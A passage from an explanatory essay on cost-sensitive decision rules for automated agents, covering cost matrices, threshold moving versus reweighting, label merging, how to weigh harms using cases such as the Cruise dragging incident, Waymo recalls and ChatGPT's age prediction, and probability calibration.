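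*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found a similar problem in 30 medical image tasks, where a decision rule set on development data could lead to poor decisions at a hospital with different base rates. It recommends estimating the new base rates, then recalibrating the classifier and resetting the decision rule.

### When is a cost matrix coherent?

Elkan gives several conditions for a cost matrix to make sense. With two labels, the wrong one must have a higher cost than the right one in each true state, which means a and b in the threshold formula must both be positive. If only one is positive, the same script is best whatever the truth is, and the agent doesn't need a classifier.

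With more scripts, one row of the matrix can be "dominated" by another, meaning that its costs are at least as high in every state. An agent that minimises expected cost has no reason to run that script. If the electric car had a script for reversing to the kerb that cost 2 after a side impact, 1,200 with a person underneath and 150 in a fire, pulling over would be better in all three states. The designer should either delete the script or recheck the figures.

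All the entries must also use the same baseline. Elkan gives an example of a matrix that breaks this rule, published with a well-known set of German credit data.

| Bank's decision | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Approve the loan | 5 | 0 |

Elkan argues that both entries in the top row must be equal, because a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash whatever the applicant would have done. The 1 is a missed profit, so it is measured against having made the loan, while the 5 for approval is measured against having made no loan.

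This mistake changes no decisions. Ling and Sheng (2008) note in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding a constant to a whole column doesn't change which script is best, because it affects all the scripts equally. Subtracting 1 from the right-hand column gives a coherent matrix in which refusing costs 0 and approving a good applicant earns 1. With either matrix, the bank should refuse if the chance of default is above 1/6.

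The totals do change, however. In scikit-learn's guide, which applies the flawed matrix to a classifier, lowering the threshold from the default of 0.5 to 0.02 cut the cost on the test set from 232 to 134. The test set has 250 applicants, 175 of them good. Compared with lending to nobody, the bank would lose 57 at the default threshold and gain 41 at the lower one, so refusing everyone would have been better than using the default.

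A comment in the guide's code also gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5, the ratio of the two costs, but Elkan's formula gives 1/6. The tuned threshold of 0.02 is far below both. Either the classifier's probabilities were inaccurate or the 750 training records were too few to tune the threshold reliably.

The collision matrix is simplified in a similar way. A stationary car blocks the lane even when someone is underneath, so the costs in the "someone there" column should strictly be 1 and 1,001, but subtracting 1 from both doesn't change which action is best. An inconsistency within a column, however, can lead to the wrong action. Suppose a designer counts the blocked lane as a cost of 1 for staying put and also counts the clear lane as a benefit of 1 for pulling over. This double counting doubles the threshold to about 0.2%. At a risk of 0.15%, the car would then pull over when it should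 stay.

### Moving the threshold or reweighting the data

A designer can account for how harmful each kind of error is either after training, by moving the decision threshold, or during training. The usual way to do it during training is to change the mix of examples so that the classifier's ordinary 50% threshold corresponds to the target threshold. Elkan proves that for a target threshold of p*, this requires multiplying the number of negative examples by p*/(1 − p*).

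For the collision car, that factor is 1/1,000. Of 200,000 recorded impacts, 1,000 trapped someone, and the designer would keep only 199 of the 199,000 harmless ones. Giving each harmless example a thousandth of the usual weight in training achieves the same thing without deleting data. Costs and base rates are interchangeable here. Ling and Sheng write that doubling the share of positive examples has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one.

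In theory, both approaches lead to the same decisions. But Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, because rebalancing had little effect on the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees of the time. Later work has found different reasons to be wary of rebalancing with neural networks.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights shifted the results early on, but after enough training most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A large network can learn to classify every training example correctly, and then there are no training mistakes left to trade off. Some kinds of regularisation, which limit how closely a network fits its data, restored part of the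 effect, but a designer would then have to tune an unrelated setting to get the intended balance between mistakes. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect of weighting faded with training.

Weights that do have an effect can make the classifier worse. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) trained one network on chest X-rays with pneumonia weighted at 99 to 1, and another without weights, whose predictions were adjusted afterwards. On the weighted objective, which should have favoured the weighted network, its loss was 0.805, against 0.749 for the other. With images of cats as the heavily weighted class, adjusting afterwards reduced the loss by 27%.

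Autor and colleagues argue that weighting reduces what the network gains from learning to tell patients apart. With pneumonia cases weighted 99 to 1, the best output is 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance. Training without weights and adjusting afterward improved final decisions less than it improved the probabilities, with gains in decisions ranging from nothing to about 6% across their tests. Weighted training still did better than unweighted training with no adjustment, so the relative harm of each error has to be taken into account at some stage.

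Changing the mix of training examples has similar drawbacks. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) rebalanced the training data for ten medical prediction tasks covering 605,842 patients, so that cases and non-cases were equally common. The models became no better at ranking patients by risk, and their probabilities became less accurate. An agent needs accurate probabilities to compare the expected losses of different scripts.

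Other results are more favorable to resampling. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, tested 45 tasks and found that tuning the threshold raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.059 on average. Tuning it after adding synthetic examples of the rare class, a method called SMOTE, raised the score by 0.076. SMOTE helped neural networks a lot and logistic regression hardly at all. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that SMOTE only slightly damaged the probabilities from tree-based classifiers and usually helped them separate the classes. Deleting examples of the common class did much more damage, especially when the rare class was very rare.

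These findings don't undermine the case for moving the threshold. Most of the gain in Musayev's tests came from the tuning, 30 of the 45 tasks used artificial data, and the F1 score is calculated without a cost matrix. SMOTE may well help a classifier learn about a rare danger, but the designer still has to set the threshold afterwards.

Weighting also has a sound theoretical basis. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) uses it to train language-model agents to decide when to stop calling tools for more information. The paper proves that if each training error counts in proportion to the payoff at stake, the ideal classifier makes the choice with the best expected payoff. An agent that relies instead on a perfectly calibrated prediction of whether it has enough information can still stop at the wrong point, because that prediction leaves out the downside of continuing. The proof applies to an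 ideal classifier, though, whereas Autor and colleagues measured what happens when a network learns imperfectly.

Moving the threshold also makes an agent that runs scripts easier to update. If the collision car moves to a city with a different base rate, or a cost changes, its designers can adjust a few numbers instead of retraining the classifier. Reweighting remains useful for classifiers that output only a label. Ling and Sheng describe a simpler remedy for classifiers whose scores rank cases correctly but aren't reliable as probabilities. The designers try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest cost.

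### Merging and splitting labels

The choice of labels can lead an agent to the wrong script. Suppose a shuttle bus detects a pale shape and gives a 20% probability to each of "adult", "child" and "fallen cyclist", and 40% to "plastic bag". The most likely label is "plastic bag", so the shuttle drives on despite a 60% chance that the shape is a person. If its designers had used a single label for people, it would have stopped. An agent that compares the expected harm of each action would stop with either set of labels, because it adds up the harm across all three kinds of person.

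Merging labels that share a script is generally a sensible precaution for a shuttle that acts on the most likely label. The test is stricter for an agent that compares expected costs, which can merge two states without changing any decision only if their columns in the cost matrix are the same or differ by a constant.

Two labels can have the same best script and still be unsafe to merge. Suppose the electric car has no evacuation script, so pulling over is the better script both after a side impact and in a battery fire. With probabilities of 91% for a side impact, 1% for a person underneath and 8% for a fire, the expected loss is 18 for pulling over and 24.9 for staying put. If the designers merge "fire" into "side impact" and use the side-impact losses for both, the expected loss becomes 10 for pulling over and 0.99 for staying put, and the car stays put in what may be a fire. This happens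 because the merged losses leave out how much worse staying put is in a fire, where the loss is 300 times as large as after a side impact.

Chan and colleagues merged 19 kinds of street-scene object into six groups with similar penalties for misclassification, partly to have fewer penalties to choose. They called the grouping a first attempt and thought a finer one would probably be better.

The agent can also merge labels case by case. Plaud and colleagues add up the probabilities of narrow labels to get the probability of each broader one, then apply the expected-cost rule to all of them. In one of their examples, the answer for a photograph of a golden retriever changed to "hunting dog" as they blurred the image, while the most-likely-label rule kept giving specific breeds, which were wrong for the blurriest versions. A broad label is useful only if the agent has a suitable script for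 it. Plaud and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can't tell which of two cancers a patient has, but can offer a treatment that works for both.

Splitting a label makes sense when it covers situations that need different scripts, as the collision car's negative reading can. Suppose half of these readings come from quiet roads, where 1 impact in 200 traps someone, and half from busy crossings, where 1 in 50 does. Averaged over both places, the chance that someone is trapped despite a negative reading is 0.13%, so a car that treats all negative readings alike should stay put, with an expected loss of about 1. If the car can tell the two places apart, it can pull over on quiet roads and stay put at crossings, which reduces its average expected loss to 0.76.

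This split needs only a map. Splitting a label by what the sensors detect is harder, because the classifier has to distinguish the new labels with fewer training examples of each. If it can't tell them apart well enough to change the choice of script, the extra label doesn't help.

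## How should the harms of each wrong branch be weighed?

The 1,000-to-1 ratio in the previous section, between the harm of dragging a person and the harm of blocking a lane, was made up. A real ratio depends partly on facts about injuries and traffic, and partly on a judgement about how much each matters. Measurement can't settle that judgement, but a designer can write down the reasoning so that other people can check it and object.

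### Filling in the cost matrix

The designer can start by describing what would physically happen if the agent ran each script in each true state. The table does this for a car that has just had a collision and can either pull over or stay put.

| Case | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Growth with time | Who bears it | Whole fleet at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over, someone underneath | Severe injury or death | No | With every metre | The trapped person | Unlikely, because such crashes are rare |
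| Pull over, nobody underneath | Almost none | Yes | None | Nobody | No harm to multiply |
| Stay put, someone underneath | Injuries from the first impact | Partly | Until rescuers arrive | The trapped person | Unlikely |
| Stay put, nobody underneath | Delay | Mostly | With every minute | Other road users | Possible, if many cars stop together |

An estimate of harm that grows with time should state the duration. Suppose blocking a lane for ten minutes does 1 unit of harm and the harm builds up evenly, so a 30-second wait does 0.05 units. If the wait would reveal anyone trapped underneath, it is justified whenever the chance that someone is there is above about 0.005%, a twentieth of the earlier threshold. In San Francisco, according to Koopman's timeline, remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds of the collision, but by then it was already pulling over.

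The harm to a trapped person also grows while the car stays still. A bystander called the emergency crews, who reached the San Francisco crash about eight minutes after it happened. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had called them. The trapped person needs rescuing under either script, so this harm adds about the same amount to both entries and doesn't affect the choice between the scripts. It would affect the value of a third script in which the car stays put and calls for help.

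Reversibility reduces the harm of a wrong branch only if somebody notices the mistake. A branch that a person could undo in a minute can still do a lot of harm if it runs unnoticed for a week. The harm entered for that branch should therefore average over early and late corrections instead of assuming a prompt one.

The matrix adds up harms to different people, so the designer should record who bears each harm before combining them. In tests by Chan and colleagues, weights that favoured the passenger over other road users made the network overlook far more people. The passenger has at least chosen to ride in the car, while a pedestrian has accepted no such risk and gains nothing from a clear lane.

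A larger fleet makes more mistakes, but that alone doesn't change the harm assigned to each one. That number needs to change when simultaneous mistakes make each other worse. For example, ten robotaxis that stop in the same street can close it, which is worse than ten delays in separate streets. Koopman cites a newspaper report from August 2023 about a long line of stopped Cruise cars blocking streets in San Francisco's North Beach, and he notes that Cruise cars had interfered with emergency responders. Needless caution can therefore injure people too. If one blocked lane in 1,000 delayed an ambulance with consequences as bad as a dragging, the average harm of a blocked lane would double from 1 to 2.

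Published valuations can provide a first estimate of how much worse one harm is than another. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, and preventing a severe injury at about a quarter of that. If a blocked lane delays 100 people by ten minutes each and their time is worth $20 an hour, the delay costs about $330, which makes a severe injury about 10,000 times as bad. If the blocked lane delays 1,000 people, the ratio is about 1,000. These valuations come largely from what people accept or pay for small changes in their own risk, so they don't show whether a risk that a company imposes on a bystander should count for more.

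The designer can then ask people, separately, how many blocked lanes they would accept to prevent one dragging. Most would accept more than ten, though many would hesitate at a million. The people asked should include pedestrians as well as the company's staff. Their answers will vary, and the designer should keep the full range instead of immediately averaging it.

### How car-safety standards grade hazards

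Car makers already grade hazards formally using ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It has three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often a vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm.

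The grades together determine an "automotive safety integrity level", which sets how rigorous the engineering has to be. If no grade is zero, adding the three grades gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

Moving off with a person underneath is S3, and C3 because neither the person nor an absent driver can prevent the harm. The level then depends heavily on how the grader describes the situation. A grader who regards it as very rare would choose E1, for a total of 7 and level A, while one who takes it to be city driving in general could choose E4 and reach level D.

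A cost matrix should not include exposure, because the posterior already reflects how rare the danger is. If a designer multiplies the cost of dragging someone by a base rate of 1 in 200, the cost falls from 1,000 to 5, and the threshold for not pulling over rises from 0.1% to 16.7%. With the detector in the previous section, an alarm at that base rate meant an 8.3% chance that someone was trapped, so the car would pull over even after an alarm.

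Severity and controllability are more useful, but their grades only rank hazards. S3 is worse than S1, but the grades don't measure how many times worse. The standard also has no scale for reversibility, and by design, its exposure grade doesn't depend on how many vehicles carry the system.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, but a system can assign a wrong label without malfunctioning. Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the Cruise crash. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as built but its design isn't good enough for the situation. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these.

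### Reading a cost ratio off a threshold

The previous section's threshold formula also works backwards. A threshold of p* implies that the extra costs of missing the danger, b, and of needless caution, a, have the ratio

b / a = (1 − p*) / p*.

Suppose a car pulls over when it is 95% sure that nobody is trapped. With a 5% chance that someone is trapped, pulling over has the lower expected harm only if dragging a person is at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as bad as blocking a lane. The car's designers have made that assumption, whether they meant to or not.

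| Certainty that nobody is trapped before the car pulls over | Highest ratio that justifies pulling over |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 |

A small increase in the required confidence, from 95% to 99.9%, raises the implied ratio of harms more than fiftyfold. The calculation can also expose inconsistencies within one vehicle. If a shuttle drives away from a stop only when it is 99.99% sure that nobody is caught in its doors, but pulls over after a collision when it is 95% sure that doing so won't injure anyone, its designers should be able to explain why they give the second injury so much less weight.

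### Are the figures falsely precise?

A common objection to cost matrices is that a figure such as 1,000 makes a guess look like a measurement. The standard reply is that nobody can avoid the guess, because any threshold, even a default of 50%, implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors.

The reply holds only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. If someone is trapped in only one of every 1,000 cases that the classifier rates at 95% safe, the car is applying a ratio of 999 at that score, not 19. An auditor has to compare the car's scores with actual outcomes to find the ratio it applies.

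An implied ratio isn't evidence of what the designer believed, because the designer might have chosen the threshold to meet a limit on missed detections or copied it from an older system. It is still fair to ask the designer to defend the ratio, because it describes the trade-off the car makes.

The main weakness of the reply is that it can't justify any particular ratio. Everyone who sets a threshold uses some ratio, but that is no reason to prefer 1,000 to 300. The better answer to the objection is to check whether the car would act differently at 300 than at 1,000.

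### How much precision does the decision need?

Suppose the detector in the previous section can also divide its negative readings into "clear" and "unclear", with these frequencies.

| Reading | If someone is trapped | If nobody is |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 80% |
| Unclear | 9% | 15% |
| Alarm | 90% | 5% |

If 1 impact in 200 traps someone, a designer can work out the best rule for every possible ratio.

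| How many times as bad as a blocked lane a dragging is | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 11 | Always pull over |
| 11 to 332 | Pull over unless there is an alarm |
| 332 to 15,920 | Pull over only on a clear reading |
| Above 15,920 | Never pull over |

Two people who set the ratio at 1,000 and 10,000 disagree tenfold about the harm but can still agree on the rule. Ratios of 300 and 1,000 lead to different rules, so that disagreement deserves more discussion. If 1 impact in 50 traps someone, the boundaries between rules fall to about 3, 82 and 3,920, and ratios of 1,000 and 10,000 no longer lead to the same rule.

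The computer scientists Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed a graph for this kind of comparison, the cost curve. Its horizontal axis combines the base rate π with the costs,

x = πb / (πb + (1 − π)a),

and its vertical axis gives a rule's expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong,

y = mx + f(1 − x).

The share of trapped people the rule misses is m, and the share of harmless impacts in which the car needlessly stays put is f. Each rule plots as a straight line from f on the left to m on the right. "Pull over unless there is an alarm" runs from 5% to 10%, and "pull over only on a clear reading" runs from 20% to 1%. They cross at x = 0.625, which corresponds to a ratio of 332 when the base rate is 1 in 200. A designer who knows only a range for x can see which rules have the lowest lines within it.

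When the range crosses a boundary, the designer can choose a rule by minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A rule's regret is how much more harm it does than the best available rule would have done, given the true ratio. The designer picks the rule whose largest regret across the range is smallest. In the table, the ratio could be anywhere from 100 to 20,000, and the figures are for 10,000 impacts, 50 of which trap someone.

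| Rule | People dragged | Lanes blocked needlessly | Cost at 100 | Cost at 20,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over unless alarm | 5 | 498 | 998 | 100,498 | 90,548 |
| Pull over only if clear | 0.5 | 1,990 | 2,040 | 11,990 | 2,040 |
| Never pull over | 0 | 9,950 | 9,950 | 9,950 | 8,953 |

Minimax regret favours pulling over only on a clear reading. A designer who instead minimised the highest possible harm would never let the car pull over, because that rule's maximum is 9,950, compared with 11,990 for pulling over only on a clear reading. Never pulling over would avoid a possible extra harm of 2,040 but risk an extra harm of nearly 9,000.

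One serious weakness of minimax regret is that it depends on the ends of the range, which are often the least reliable figures. If the upper end were above about 34,000 instead of 20,000, the minimax-regret choice would be never to pull over.

The method's recommendation also depends on which cost the designer holds fixed. The table fixes the cost of a blocked lane at 1 and varies the cost of a dragging. If the designer instead fixes the cost of a dragging at 20,000 and sets the cost of a blocked lane at either 1 or 200, the ratios are still 20,000 and 100, but the method now recommends pulling over unless there is an alarm. The recommendation changes because mistakes at the lower ratio, which mostly block lanes, now count 200 times as much. Assigning a probability to each ratio and averaging the costs has the same problem.

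So a designer who uses minimax regret still has to judge which cost is uncertain. The method is most useful for ruling out a choice that would be disastrous at one end of the range, such as the first rule in the table.

### Expected cost or a hard limit?

Some people object to weighing a severe harm to one person against minor delays to many. Under the expected-cost rule, enough delays always outweigh one person being dragged under a car, even though that person gains nothing from other people's quicker journeys. The alternative is to set a hard limit on the worst error and reduce the other harms as far as that limit allows.

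In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, with two possible states, the best way to keep one error below a chosen rate while making the other as rare as possible is to compare P(reading | someone) / P(reading | nobody) with a single cutoff. The expected-cost rule uses the same ratio, but Neyman and Pearson set the cutoff from the permitted error rate, without using base rates or costs.

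Suppose the car may pull over in at most 2% of cases where someone is trapped. If it pulls over only on clear readings, it does so in 1% of those cases. Adding the unclear readings would raise that to 10%, so the car may pull over only when the reading is clear. The full form of the method would use the remaining 1% by having the car also pull over on a random one in nine unclear readings, but that would be hard to justify to anyone the car then dragged. The table compares this limit with the expected-cost rule at a ratio of 1,000.

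| Impacts that trap someone | Expected-cost rule | Limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Pull over unless alarm | Pull over only if clear |
| 1 in 200 | Pull over only if clear | Pull over only if clear |
| 1 in 10 | Never pull over | Pull over only if clear |

Where trapped people are very rare, the limit is more cautious. If 100 in a million impacts leave someone under the car, the limit prevents nine draggings and blocks about 150,000 more lanes, or nearly 17,000 for each dragging prevented. Where 1 impact in 10 traps someone, the limit is less cautious, and over a million impacts it lets the car drag 1,000 people to keep 720,000 lanes clear, or 720 lanes per person. A fixed limit therefore trades blocked lanes against the same injury at very different rates from place to place, and it doesn't always protect people better.

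A chance constraint instead caps the probability of a bad outcome given what the agent has just observed, so it takes the base rate into account. For example, the car might be allowed to pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is at most 0.1%. With two scripts, this is a threshold that leads to the same decisions as a cost ratio of 999. Much of the dispute disappears in this case, because people who insist on a strict enough limit and people who assign a high enough cost will build cars that behave the same way.

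With more scripts, the two approaches can give different results. The electric car in the previous section had a 2% chance of a person underneath and an 8% chance of a battery fire. If no script may have more than a 1% chance of a severe outcome, the car can't pull over or stay put, but it can evacuate. Without an evacuation script, the limit would rule out every remaining script, while the expected-cost rule would still rank them.

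Hard limits have practical advantages. A regulator can test a car's miss rate on a closed track without knowing how often people get trapped or agreeing with the company about how harmful a delay is. A limit also stays the same if the company later decides that blocked lanes are worse than it had thought.

A designer can use both by minimising expected cost within a limit and then calculating the trade-off the limit imposes. In the first row of the table, the limit causes nearly 17,000 blocked lanes for each dragging it prevents. If the designer would defend that trade-off, the limit can stay. If not, either the limit is too strict for that location or the cost matrix undervalues the injury.

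### Frequent nuisances and rare injuries

The people who weigh these harms see some much more often than others. A stranded robotaxi annoys the people behind it, usually leads to a complaint and may appear in the news. A severe injury like the one in San Francisco may not happen for millions of miles. A team that weighed the harms using past incidents would probably have had many strandings to count but no case of a car dragging someone.

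One possible example is Koopman's suggestion, introduced with "One can imagine", that anger over stranded robotaxis influenced Cruise's design. The circumstances fit, since tension with the city over congestion and blocked emergency vehicles was high, and public hearings before a state regulator had been particularly contentious. But this is conjecture, as Koopman cites no record of anyone at Cruise making that trade.

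Safety is also a reason to pull over, since another vehicle can hit a car stopped in a traffic lane. The industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash is "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that such a stop isn't necessarily the lowest-risk option available. A team that took the term literally could have chosen the pullover without considering public anger.

Whatever happened at Cruise, a designer can guard against this bias by setting the weight of a rare injury before any complaints arrive, and by estimating it from the physical consequences instead of the number of past cases. It also helps to record who bears each harm, because the company hears directly from delayed drivers and answers for their complaints, but people who will be hit by a car in the future don't yet know they have a reason to complain.

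### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI made a judgement of this kind for ChatGPT's age prediction, which affects a very large number of people. Each user is either an adult or a minor, and the scripts are the standard version of the chatbot and a restricted one. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI announced that when it was not confident about someone's age, it would default to the under-18 version and let adults prove their age. It also said it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

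OpenAI began the wider rollout in January 2026. Since August, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company has automatically placed anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a version with study tools, break reminders and stricter rules on topics such as self-harm and sexual content. It can do this even when a user gave an adult date of birth.

The default makes sense mainly because placing an adult in the teen version is easier to reverse than placing a teenager in the adult version. The adult can take a selfie or upload an identity document through Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the image within seven days, that OpenAI never receives it, and that OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it. An adult willing to verify therefore faces the mistake only once. A 14-year-old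 in the adult version has little reason to report the error and may not know about it.

However, reversing the mistake also burdens the user, and the burden varies from person to person. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who were placed in the teen version and objected to handing over more personal details to get out. One called it a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to delete their account if asked for one. These anecdotes show that some adults object, but not how many. An adult who refuses to verify keeps the restrictions indefinitely. According to the help page, verification isn't available for every account, although adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time.

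OpenAI has said which mistake it considers worse, but its announcements don't give the threshold, so outsiders can't work out how many times worse. Neither the announcements nor the press reports on the system give a rate for adults wrongly placed in the teen version.

The system also made the opposite mistake, at one point classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026). Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof.

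The missing error rate for adults could matter a great deal. Suppose a billion people use ChatGPT each week, 100 million of them minors, and the system correctly identifies 88% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. The teen version would have 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of its users would be misclassified adults. If the system flagged only 1% of adults, that share would be about 9%.

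Outside tests suggest that the cautious default doesn't operate for some minors. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they entered about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

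If the 12% miss rate applied to accounts like these, and the errors were independent, the chance of missing even three in a row would be about 0.2%. So either the rate is much higher for teenagers who claim to be adults, or the system needs more than a week of activity. New accounts run by adult testers may also lack signals that real teenagers give. None of these explains well why the system ignored a direct statement of age.

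*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of children's access to chatbots, found a similar gap between recognising a user's age and acting on it. Researchers ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT and four other chatbots in December 2025 and January 2026, using prompts typical of children aged 5 to 11. When the prompts explicitly revealed the child's age, the chatbots estimated it with 93% to 99% accuracy when asked. None of them blocked the child, although their providers' policies bar unsupervised under-13s. Changing the cost matrix would achieve nothing in cases like these, because the chatbot's inference about the user never reaches the part of the system that chooses the script.

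The benefit of the teen version also depends on how well it works. Common Sense Media tested 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the August launch. The share of replies naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share encouraging the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, and neither round compared the teen version with the adult one, so a designer can't use the results to set the harm value needed here. They are still a reason not to set the harm at zero for a minor who gets the teen version.

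OpenAI's incentives differ from those of a robotaxi company, because it gets complaints when it mistakes an adult for a minor, while a missed minor is likely to go unnoticed. Caution may also cost OpenAI revenue, since it shows no advertisements in the teen version. Both incentives would tend to push it towards treating more people as adults, though they don't show how it chose its threshold.

The harm of a wrong classification can change even if the classifier doesn't. OpenAI has planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotic text conversations, but in March 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Suppose treating a minor as an adult is now four times as bad as restricting an adult. Users should then get the teen version if the chance that they are minors is above 20%. If erotic content made treating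 a minor as an adult 19 times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold should fall to 5%, and many more adults would have to prove their age.

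## Can the probabilities behind each branch be trusted?

The expected-cost rule finds the best script only if its probabilities are right. They can be wrong if the classifier is poorly calibrated, conditions have changed since its training, or the scene fits none of its labels. Small errors matter when the threshold is low. The collision car in the earlier sections should pull over only if the chance that someone is trapped is below about 0.1%, so it has to distinguish a 0.05% chance from a 0.5% chance.

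### Poor calibration

Suppose the car estimates a 0.05% chance that someone is trapped in each of 10,000 collisions, but someone is trapped in 50 of them, or 0.5%. The car calculates an expected loss of 0.5 for pulling over and about 1 for staying put, so it pulls over, even though the real expected loss from pulling over is 5.

Expected calibration error, a standard summary of calibration, would miss this problem. It averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of cases with similar stated probabilities, weighted by group size. The gap here is 0.45 percentage points, which would look excellent in most applications. A designer should check calibration near the thresholds where the agent switches scripts, and compare any gap with the size of the threshold.

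Temperature scaling is a common fix for overconfident networks. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. The designer chooses T using held-out data. With two labels, this divides the log odds by T. If T is 1.5, a probability of 60% becomes 57%, but one of 0.05% becomes 0.63%, which is more than twelve times as high and crosses the car's threshold. Held-out data rarely contain enough examples of trapped people to test probabilities that small, so T mostly reflects how well the network does on ordinary cases.

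### Conditions that differ from the training data

The earlier formula for adjusting a posterior to a new base rate fails if the sensor readings for the same danger also change, for example at night. Suppose the car's detector finds 90% of trapped people by day but only 70% at night, with a false alarm rate of 5% at both times. If 1 impact in 200 traps someone, the risk after a negative reading rises from 0.05% by day to 0.16% at night. The car should therefore pull over by day and stay where it is at night, but a classifier trained on daytime data gives 0.05% in both cases.

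Routine monitoring might not catch the change. Nearly all of the detector's alarms are false, so the share of collisions that trigger one would barely differ between day (5.4%) and night (5.3%). To find the problem, someone has to establish what happened in a sample of night-time collisions.

Self-driving cars have to handle changes such as road works. In June 2026 Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes this to the software failing to recognise the zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In April, six cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp-closure signs without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed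 lanes.

Waymo's update improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. That precaution can help even if recognition stays imperfect, because slowing down needlessly does little harm and the threshold for it should therefore be low.

The problem recurred when Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three incidents followed a software update on 6 November meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles and removed the dangerous branch altogether by stopping all freeway trips while it worked on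 a remedy.

Wilkins quotes an official description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This suggests that recognition errors were at least part of the cause, although a car could also recognise a closure and drive in anyway. The new incidents may have happened because the autumn's road works differed from those Waymo had prepared for, or because the June update was too weak.

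Waymo's other November recall, over intersections where a person directs traffic, is poor evidence about classification. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then its view of the officer was briefly blocked. The car may have labelled everything correctly but failed to retain an instruction.

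### Scenes that fit no label

A classifier normally has to divide a total probability of one among the labels it has, even when none of them fits. Most neural networks do this with the softmax function, which turns a raw score sₖ for each label into

P(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Softmax turns scores of 6, 3 and 2 into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. It turns scores of −4, −7 and −8 into the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. If low scores meant a poor fit, the probabilities wouldn't show it. A designer could look at the raw scores instead, but ordinary training doesn't teach a network to give low scores to strange scenes.

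One remedy is to add a label for everything else. Suppose a car detects flashing lights ahead and has labels only for a police car on a call and a tow truck at work. The lights are weaving slowly across every lane, which is rare for either vehicle.

| State | Share of such scenes | Chance of this reading | Posterior with two labels | Posterior with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police car on a call | 60% | 0.020% | 96.9% | 53.6% |
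| Tow truck at work | 39% | 0.001% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Anything else | 1% | 1% | (no label) | 44.7% |

With two labels, the car assigns nearly all the probability to a police car on a call. Adding a third label lowers that probability enough to justify slowing down. The 1% in the bottom row is the least reliable figure, because nobody can measure how often unforeseen situations produce a given reading. Training on a collection of unusual scenes helps only with situations that resemble them.

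The extra label also needs a cautious script, unlike Uber's "other" label in Tempe, which led the software to assume that the object would stay still.

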